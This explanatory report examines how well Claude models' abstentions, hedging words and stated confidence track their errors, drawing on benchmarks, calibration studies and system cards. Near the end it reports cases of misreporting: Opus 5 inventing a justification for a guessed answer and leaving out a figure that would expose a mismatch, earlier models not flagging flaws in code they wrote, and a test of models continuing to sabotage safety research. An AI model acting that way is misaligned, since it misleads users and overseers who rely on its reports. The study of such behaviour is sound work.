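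The choice of questions may have worked against Claude. When several questions were similar, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Claude 4 models probably share many gaps in knowledge with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new test than on the original, by 3.5 to 4.4 F1 points, while the average across all models hardly changed. The effect is too small to change the overall findings.

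### What a "hallucination rate" is a rate of

Published figures for how often a model makes things up can differ by a factor of about three for the same number of wrong answers, depending on which total that number is divided by. Here are three versions for SimpleQA Verified.

| Model | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
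|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 20% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 24% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 89% | 46% |

Opus 4 looks far more reliable than GPT-5 in the middle column because it usually declined when it failed to give the right answer, while GPT-5 nearly always gave a wrong one. Opus 4 does no better in the last column, so when the models do give an answer, the two deserve about equal trust.

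Artificial Analysis uses the middle version. Its hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This seems like a natural way to measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but it has two drawbacks.

The first is that a model that knows little can still have a very good hallucination rate. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests about a billion parameters. A model that small knows few expert facts, and it can only have reached 1% by declining or half-answering nearly every question it didn't get right.

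The hallucination rate also tends to rise as a model learns more, even if its judgement about when to answer stays perfect. Suppose a calibrated model has an 80% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 20% chance on 40. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it answers only the 60, getting 48 right and 12 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 12/52, or 23%. If it then learns enough to have an 80% chance on 90 questions, with 10 left at 20%, it gets 72 right and 18 wrong, and the rate rises to 18/28, or 64%. The model followed the best possible policy and got 80% of its answers right both times, but the rate rose because there were fewer easy abstentions in the denominator.

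### Newer Claude models answer more often

Something similar seems to have happened to Claude. The table gives results on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Where Artificial Analysis published only accuracy and the index, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the index. Where it published accuracy and the hallucination rate, the share is calculated from those two figures. Rounding could change most of the figures in the table by about a point, and those in the last column by a few points.

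| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 (maximum effort) | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 63% |

Opus 4.1 had the highest index of all the models in the original paper. Its share of right answers was only 3 points lower than GPT-5's, while its share of wrong answers was 18 points lower. Jackson and colleagues attributed this to better calibration, and the figures support that explanation.

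They also class Haiku 4.5, too generously, as a model with little knowledge but high reliability. Its 26% hallucination rate makes it look more reliable than it was. Leaving partial answers aside, it was right on about 42% of the questions it answered, so it would have scored higher on the test by answering none. It abstained often but not often enough, much like Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA Verified.

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 5, right answers rose by 25 points and wrong answers fell by about 7, while partial answers and abstentions together fell by more than half. But when Opus 5 doesn't give the right answer, it is more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a wrong one. *AA-Omniscience* can't show how much of this increase is a harmless effect of knowing more and how much comes from Opus 5 being too willing to guess. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but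 also answered more often when it was uncertain, which suggests that guessing too readily explains some of the increase.

Other reports on these models show that how well a model appears to do depends on the measure. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls Opus 5 more prone to hallucinations than Fable 5. Opus 5 did give slightly more wrong answers as a share of all questions (24% compared with 22%), but as a share of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, the rates are too close to tell apart from rounded figures.

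In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54 compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate at 11%. If $h$ is that rate as a fraction and $I$ is the index, the accuracy in per cent must be

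$$R = \frac{I + 100h}{1 + h} = \frac{54 + 11}{1.11} \approx 59$$

Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and under 5% wrong, and leaves about 37% partly answered or unanswered. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong, and leaves 10%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones, which is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. These figures are the clearest sign that a leading Claude model answers when it should abstain, at least for users who would penalize errors as heavily as the index does. They also show that a model can answer well over half of these questions correctly and still decline most of the rest.

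Claude Opus 5.5 seems to be more careful than Fable 5.1. At maximum effort its index is 48, and its accuracy is at most about 66%, because the three highest accuracies (68%, 67% and 66%) belong to other models or settings. So at most about 18% of its answers were wrong, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1.

Some of the answers credited to Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8. Fable has safeguards that block some questions about biology and cybersecurity, and Artificial Analysis labels its Fable runs with a "fallback", which for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so none of these figures describe its newest model.

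### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each major model. The most widely circulated 100Q-Hard figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, whose card dates from April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports second-hand figures of 60.1% correct and 12.9% unsure. If the three grades add up to 100%, then 27.0% of the answers were wrong and the net score was 33.1. By Artificial Analysis' definition, the hallucination rate would be 27.0/39.9, or 68%.

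This looks a lot like the independent result for Fable 5, which got 65% right and 22% wrong. In both cases, a 2026 Claude model attempted close to 90% of the hard questions and got roughly 70% to 75% of its attempts right. The models and questions differ, so this isn't a replication, but Anthropic's test doesn't appear to make its own model look better than it is.

A set like 100Q-Hard is useful mainly for comparing Claude models with each other, and even those comparisons are imprecise. If the name means that it has 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Giving every model the same questions removes part of that error, but a change of two or three points between versions would still be weak evidence of a real difference. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the questions are internal.

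The Artificial Analysis benchmark does better on both counts. It has 60 times as many questions, if the other benchmark's name reflects its size, and Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of them publicly. On version 1.1, 86 models scored almost identically on the public and private questions, so it's unlikely that developers have gained much by training on the public ones. However, the headline figures don't separate abstentions from partial answers, and a single automated grader scores all the answers.

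Neither test records how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined. If Claude abstains on 13% of the questions, it might have answered only 5% of those correctly, in which case abstaining was good judgement, or it might have answered 60% correctly, in which case it withheld many correct answers. Measuring this needs only a second run in which the model must answer every question. Barkan and colleagues used the same design to score models on coding tasks they might have declined.

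Closed-book tests also don't cover what Claude should do in most products, where it can search. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score nearly 100% on SimpleQA Verified. A model that can search should look up the answer when it recognises that it doesn't know, so an unnecessary abstention leads to one extra search instead of a lost answer. It therefore makes sense to require higher confidence before answering from memory.

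### Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

All these tests use a fixed penalty, but a model that understood the decision would also change its behaviour when the penalty changed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and *Humanity's Last Exam*. The prompt stated that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points (the same quantity as $c$) and "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. The penalty varied up to 100, where a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models also had to state their confidence.

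The models hardly responded to higher penalties for wrong answers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, where they were wrong most of the time, their abstention rate stayed roughly flat as the penalty rose, when it should have increased. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because the penalty doesn't change the chance of an error.

With penalties of 10 or more, the ten models lost heavily on *Humanity's Last Exam*, scoring between −0.52 and −0.86. For comparison, a model that answers every question, gets 25% right and loses 100 points for each error averages 0.25 − 75 = −74.75 points, which Wang and colleagues would divide by 101 to give −0.74.

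Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above it and treating the rest as abstentions. Every model's score improved, with GPT-5 nano going from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. The researchers conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty and failed to act on it.

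The rule improved scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*, but all ten models still scored below zero, so never answering would have beaten every one of them. Scores stayed negative because the models' stated confidence was much too high. Qwen3-Next's averaged 93.5%, with an ECE of 0.82, so many wrong answers passed even a strict cut-off. On the easier GPQA questions, the same rule left nine of the ten models with positive scores (averaged over all penalties), though the gains were smaller. The poor results on *Humanity's Last Exam* therefore reflect poor calibration as well as poor decisions about when to answer.

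The prompt may also have contributed, since it told models to "provide your best answer" even though they were allowed to abstain. A second version added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, which changed almost nothing. But that version kept the original phrase, so it doesn't fully rule out the prompt's influence.

Wang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but no Claude model. Their result is good reason to suspect that Claude would also ignore the penalty, but it doesn't establish this, because Claude 4 abstained at a very different rate from most of its rivals. The closest evidence on Claude comes from the coding contracts, where the Sonnet models became choosier after failures. But the penalty for failure never varied there, so the experiment shows that their acceptance rate can change, not that it responds to the size of the penalty.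 Wang and colleagues' test would be easy to run on Claude because it needs only prompts and replies.

Kumaran (2026), however, found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later commit to an answer or abstain considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the open model Gemma 4, shifting the activations linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

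The two findings are compatible. At a fixed penalty for errors, a model can abstain on the questions where its stated confidence is lowest, as Kumaran's result implies, and still abstain on about the same number when the penalty changes, as Wang and colleagues found. If Claude works the same way, it would abstain on the questions where it is least confident, but how often it did so would depend more on its training than on the user's needs.

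A developer who knows the penalty for a wrong answer, $c$, can set the threshold outside the model. Wang and colleagues did this by asking Claude for a probability with each answer and discarding answers whose probability was below $c/(1+c)$. This rule depends on the probabilities being accurate. In Ghosh and Panday's trivia test, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated a mean confidence of 88% and was right 46% of the time. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so many of its wrong answers would probably have passed. The developer could fix much of this by first using questions with known answers to work out how far to lower the stated probabilities, if the new questions are similar to the old ones.

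## Do Claude's hedging words track its error rate?

Most of Claude's answers contain neither a refusal nor a numerical confidence estimate, so readers can judge its confidence only from its wording. Claude might say "It's Nouakchott", or it might hedge with "I think it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". Hedges help readers if hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones.

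To test this, researchers ask a model questions with known answers without mentioning confidence, so that any hedges are ones an ordinary user would see. They label the wording of each reply, convert the label into a rank or a probability, and compare it with whether the answer was right.

Hedging is hard to label consistently. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted replies into three levels, which were hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" and ordinary flat statements) and assertive ("definitely"). At first they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed on all 359 replies that both had scored. The result therefore depends a lot on how the levels are defined, and many readers would count "likely" as a hedge.

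Converting words to probabilities adds another source of error. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its predictions were typically about 7 points from the average human rating. But the test set included only the 1,622 sentences with at least three ratings close to the norm, so it left out the sentences on which people disagreed most. Only 64 of the test sentences expressed high confidence, although models usually sound highly confident.

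### What a hedge is worth

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, hedging 40 answers and stating 60 plainly, and gets 73 right. If 70% of the hedged answers and 75% of the plain ones are right, a reader learns almost nothing from the hedges about which answers are wrong. If the shares are 40% and 95%, the hedges are very useful for spotting likely errors, even though the model's accuracy and number of hedges are the same.

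The table also includes two extremes, a model that never hedges and one that always does. Its figures are based on the assumption that readers take a hedge to mean 75% confidence and a plain statement to mean 95%.

| Case | Hedged answers right | Plain answers right | Apparent overconfidence | AUROC | Errors found by checking only hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | – | 73 of 100 | 22 points | 0.50 | 0 of 27 |
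| Uninformative hedges | 28 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 14 points | 0.53 | 12 of 27 |
| Informative hedges | 16 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 14 points | 0.83 | 24 of 27 |
| Always hedges | 73 of 100 | – | 2 points | 0.50 | 27 of 27, after 100 checks |

Blanket caution has the smallest overconfidence gap, at 2 points, but it doesn't help the reader choose which answers to check. The two middle rows have the same overconfidence and the same ECE (0.14), yet a reader who checks the 40 hedged answers finds twice as many errors in one row as in the other. Checking 40 answers at random would find about 11 errors, so the uninformative hedges are barely better than chance.

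When there are only two levels of wording, AUROC depends on just two rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h_w - h_r}{2}$$

Here $h_w$ is the share of wrong answers that are hedged, and $h_r$ is the share of right answers that are hedged. If a model hedges more on both right and wrong answers, and the two rates rise by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change. A study can't show whether hedges are informative if it reports only how often a model hedges, or only how many of its errors it hedged.

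Some evidence suggests that language models hedge out of habit. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates genuine markers of uncertainty from "performed" ones, and finds about twice the density of the performed kind in machine-written texts as in texts by human experts or non-experts.

### Early models rarely hedged

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023, including Claude 1, Claude 2 and the smaller Claude Instant. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice exam questions under 49 prompts, then searched the replies for 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty.

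With the standard prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. The multiple-choice format probably contributed, since "(A)" is a natural reply. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking explicitly for expressions of confidence raised it to 65%.

Across all prompts, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time. Answers with expressions of uncertainty were right 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, though the confident phrases greatly overstated accuracy. But these figures pool all nine models, and LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant hedged more than the larger ones. If weaker models both hedge more and make more mistakes, part of the 21-point gap reflects differences between models, and the gap overstates how well any one model's hedging tracks its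 own errors.

The study gives no separate error rates for Claude. It reports that Claude 2 used expressions of certainty and doubt more evenly than the GPT and LLaMA-2 chat models, most of which used more expressions of certainty than doubt.

Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to post-training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example replies used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. An open-source reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. This is more direct evidence than the earlier experiment with numerical confidence scores, because the reward model was scoring words. The scores also suggest that training discourages expressions of doubt more than it encourages expressions of certainty.

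That reward model was trained on four public datasets of human preferences, one of them Anthropic's. The datasets showed a small human bias against hedging, with expressions of doubt in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Anthropic's current training data may well differ, so this is weak evidence about newer Claude models.

### Claude's unprompted hedges on factual questions

Tao and colleagues give separate figures for two Claude models on SimpleQA. They prompted the models with either the question alone or the question plus an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The small model trained on crowdworkers' ratings then converted the wording of each reply into a confidence score.

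| Model | ECE, question only | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, question only | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Both Claude models sounded far more certain than their accuracy justified when they weren't instructed to express uncertainty, and their wording was a weak guide to which answers were right. Sonnet 4 improved a great deal on both measures when given that instruction. Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it.

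The AUROC figures don't establish that Claude's hedging words track its error rate, because they count an abstention as an answer given with zero confidence. A model can therefore score well by declining questions, even if its hedges are worthless. Suppose it declines a share $d$ of the questions it fails to get right and expresses equal confidence in all its other answers. Its AUROC is then $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$. Declining 23% of those questions would produce Sonnet 4's score of 0.62, and declining 64% would produce 0.82. On the similar SimpleQA Verified test, Sonnet 4 left unanswered about three quarters of the questions it didn't get right, so 64% is quite plausible.

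The ECE excludes abstentions, so the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 reflects a change in how Sonnet 4 worded its answers. But softening every answer equally would also lower the ECE of a badly overconfident model, so Sonnet 4 may have hedged more on the answers that were likely to be wrong or just hedged more on all of them. Telling these apart would require an AUROC computed on attempted answers only.

These results also cover only short factual answers from two older models. They are weak evidence about how Claude hedges in medical or legal advice, where a reply may contain dozens of claims and a single "consult a professional" at the end.

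Hedges can be informative when the prompt asks for them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted hedges, stated confidence numbers and token probabilities in 80 models, including Claude 3. Hedges gave the best calibration and discrimination overall on MMLU-Pro. However, small models often ignored the required format, and the model judging the wording rated those replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, which inflated the small models' discrimination scores.

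### A cleaner test on other models

Sadi and colleagues excluded abstentions, so their results show how informative the hedges themselves were. They tested five open-weight models, none of them Claude, on 142 factual questions in May 2026. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a crucial detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

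Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 (chance is 0.5). The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so a reader who checked every hedged answer would still miss three quarters of the errors. Those two rates give an AUROC of about 0.57, which differs slightly from the reported figure because the study used a third level of wording.

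When a question is incomplete, such as one that asks for a chief's tribe without identifying the chief, a model that answers has to guess and should say so. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions. But they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

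The researchers instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and used the lowest reasoning settings available. Claude could do better or worse. The experiment would be easy to repeat on Claude because it requires only questions and replies.

### Matching errors and matching the model's own uncertainty

Like stated numbers, hedging words can match the model's own uncertainty without tracking whether its answer is correct. If a model gives the correct answer in only 10 of 20 samples, saying "I think" with that answer faithfully reflects its uncertainty, even though the answer is right.

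Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this kind of faithfulness in 16 models, using a score introduced in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). A judge model splits each reply into $N$ separate claims and rates how decisively the wording presents each one, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate internal confidence from how well 20 further replies agree with the claim. The faithfulness of a reply is

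$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}_n - \text{conf}_n\bigr|$$

One example in the paper is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the judge rates the first claim 1.0 for decisiveness and the second 0.5, and the model's confidence is 1.0 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so $F$ is 0.8. The reply loses points because "possibly" expresses more doubt about the date than the model's confidence warrants.

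The score for a whole test is the average of $F$, with equal weight on every level of confidence from 0 to 1. Otherwise a model that was confident about nearly everything could score well by never hedging. With this weighting, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5.

With no instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores over ten tests ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many replies had no hedges, even when the model was very unsure. Using the best of four simple instructions for each model and test raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

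The MetaFaith method adds a system prompt that describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple instruction, with little change in accuracy. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.75. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith replies to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

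But the score has the same weakness as apparent overconfidence. A model that worded every claim at a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75 without distinguishing between claims. GPT-4o mini's result is no higher than that. The human preference suggests that the prompts did more than hedge every claim equally, but the score alone can't show this.

Liu and colleagues also found that faithfulness was only weakly related to ordinary calibration error in most of the models, so improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write half of the MetaFaith prompts but didn't test the method on any Claude model.

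A model's hedges might still be useful if each one consistently matched a level of confidence, for example if "perhaps" always meant 80%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, again not including Claude. For each hedge, they computed the model's average internal confidence when using it on one set of questions, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when using the same hedge on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same test and by 0.26 on other tests.

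Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from test to test, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether that model hedged at all was more informative than whether it said "probably" or "possibly".

### Opus 4.8 and flaws in its own code

Anthropic's best-known recent claim about expressed doubt, made at the launch of Claude Opus 4.8, is that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 "to allow flaws in code it has written to pass unremarked". ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8*, which dates the release to 28 May 2026, points out that the figure is self-reported. The test measured whether the model mentioned the flaws in a coding session when it summarised the session.

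This is valuable, since a programmer who reads only the summary will otherwise assume the code works. But it isn't calibration, because it covers only sessions that have flaws. Suppose 20 of 100 sessions contain flaws. One model warns in 18 of those and in 8 of the 80 sound ones. Another warns in the same 18 and in 72 of the sound ones. Both fail to warn in 10% of the flawed sessions, but 69% of the first model's warnings are justified, compared with 20% of the second's, the same rate as warning at random.

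The claim concerns $h_w$ and leaves out $h_r$. Anthropic's announcement also gives a ratio without the two rates behind it, and a fall from 40% to 10% would matter much more to a programmer than a fall from 4% to 1%. The change in $h_w$ is also hard to interpret. A model may leave a flaw out of its summary because it missed the flaw or because it noticed it and didn't report it, so better debugging would improve the result without any change in candour.

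### How readers interpret hedges

Even a well-placed hedge is useful only if readers interpret it correctly. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer 89% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, 10% when it expressed doubt, and 86% when it expressed neither, so they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

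Unhedged answers from the models that Sadi and colleagues tested were right only 60% of the time, which makes the shortage of hedges a more serious problem.

Milder hedges divided readers. The table shows how many people relied on each opening.

| Opening | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
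| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm confident it's" | 92% |

With 25 people, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But 17 people relied on "likely" and only 6 on "probable", although most dictionaries treat the two words as near-synonyms. The awkward phrasing may explain part of that gap. "I think" split the group almost in half between people who would use the answer and people who would check it.

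Models also have trouble choosing among such phrases. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, none of them Claude, by giving them simulated forecasts and having them pick from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase for the same forecast, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving them the most likely value directly didn't fix this, so a model can choose the wrong phrase even when it has the right number.

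Readers can learn what a model's hedges mean if the model uses them well. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds with feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When the AI always expressed certainty about right answers and doubt about wrong ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time.

Two other groups saw five misleading answers among the first 20 questions, then 30 questions in which every wrong answer was hedged and every right answer was stated confidently. The group that had seen hedged right answers recovered, and chose correctly 98% of the time in the later rounds, compared with only 86% for the group that had seen confident wrong answers. This second group also began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Each group had only 25 people,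 but the difference suggests that a few early confident errors can make a model's later hedges less useful, even when it hedges all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

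## Does Claude's expressed confidence reflect its internal state?

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The finding comes from a review of the model's training that compared the confidence of its replies with the doubt in the reasoning it wrote beforehand. It is therefore evidence about how faithfully Claude conveys its confidence, and doesn't show how often the confident answers were right.

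### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

During the final phase of reinforcement learning, Opus 5 tended to state a final answer more confidently than its reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics. This was the clearest worrying pattern in Anthropic's review of about 1.5 million episodes across thousands of training environments. Software based on Opus 4.8 summarised the episodes, Claude models also read about 400 in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

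In one example, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat net into a cube. In its reasoning, it recalled that the usual answer to such puzzles is B, noted that the net was unclear, and settled on B. It then claimed in its reply that only B kept the diagonals consistent when folded, though it had not checked this in its reasoning.

More rarely, the reply gave a different answer from the one in the reasoning. When asked how likely a piece of software was to compile, Opus 5 settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then replied 0.82 without explaining the change. If 0.85 was the right probability, the change adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, so it hardly affects calibration.

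Anthropic inferred the doubt from this written reasoning, not from the model's activations or repeated sampling. The method misses any doubt the model doesn't write down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this objection to Anthropic's assessment of the previous Opus model, and adds that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The method could also find too much doubt, since a model may write "Hmm" out of habit. Repeated sampling would have helped detect this. If Opus 5 chose B on the cube puzzle in 20 out of 20 samples, it was less unsure than its reasoning suggested.

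Anthropic doesn't say how many cases there were, but even 1,500 would be only 0.1% of the episodes. For internal use of the model, it reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions were at least as misleading about the underlying computation as the following example. On a multiple-choice question about working capital, Opus 5 calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It tried to guess the answer key, chose $3,600, and left the total for current liabilities out of its reply because that figure would have exposed the mismatch.

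A rate per completion may understate how often the model does this when it is stuck. If one completion in 1,000 involves a question the model can't solve, 0.01% of all completions equals 10% of the completions with such questions.

Anthropic doesn't propose a cause. Rewards for correct answers encourage guessing, as described earlier, but they don't explain the invented justifications as well. Under a grader that checks only the final letter, admitting to the guess wouldn't have lowered Claude's reward.

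### Other evidence on Opus 5

Anthropic's other measures don't all agree with the training review. A judge model checked about 3,200 simulated investigations for reasoning that would surprise someone who had read only the reply, and flagged significantly less of it in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether the models would continue sabotaging safety research, and found a discrepancy between reasoning and output in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5, compared with 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. These tests cover quite different tasks from the mathematical ones where the training review found most of its cases.

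People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with internal records, and Mythos 5 judged that the draft understated measurements of this pattern. Anthropic revised the draft and says it plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

Its existing overconfidence test asks the model for the exact command to run software that it didn't see in training. A teammate supplies an example that wouldn't work, and the model should read the documentation instead of guessing. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, takes this as a sign that the test has a problem, given the other observations. A simpler explanation is that the test measures whether a model looks up a command before running it, which a model can learn to do while still presenting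 a guess at a maths problem as a solution.

The finding about Opus 5 may not hold for the current Opus, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade. Claude Mythos 5.2 has shown a different kind of overconfidence. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic calling the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing scientific work. A model could make that mistake without any private doubt, so it isn't evidence of the same fault.

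### How a familiar name can switch off doubt

Written reasoning can't show why a model had no doubt. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking inside the network for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features made particular words in a reply more or less likely.

When asked in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Base-model training rewards plausible guesses, and post-training had taught the assistant to decline.

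The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in any chat prompt. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model recognises a name, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive.

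To test this account, the researchers changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features on the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. Both interventions changed the model's behaviour in the predicted direction, which is much better evidence for the account than a correlation between features and replies.

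The circuit can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy but not for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to answer the question about Karpathy.

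| | The model knows the fact | The model doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Correct answer (Michael Jordan's sport) | Invented answer (Karpathy's paper) |
| Unfamiliar name | Needless abstention | Justified abstention (Michael Batkin's sport) |

The needless abstention is a prediction based on the circuit, and none of these examples shows it. If the prediction is right, the same mechanism would make Claude too confident about famous people and too cautious about obscure ones.

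The "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so Haiku's internal state differed between a fact it knew and one it invented. Yet it named the paper without hedging. At least some of the doubt may have been present internally without affecting the wording.

### How far the circuit can be trusted

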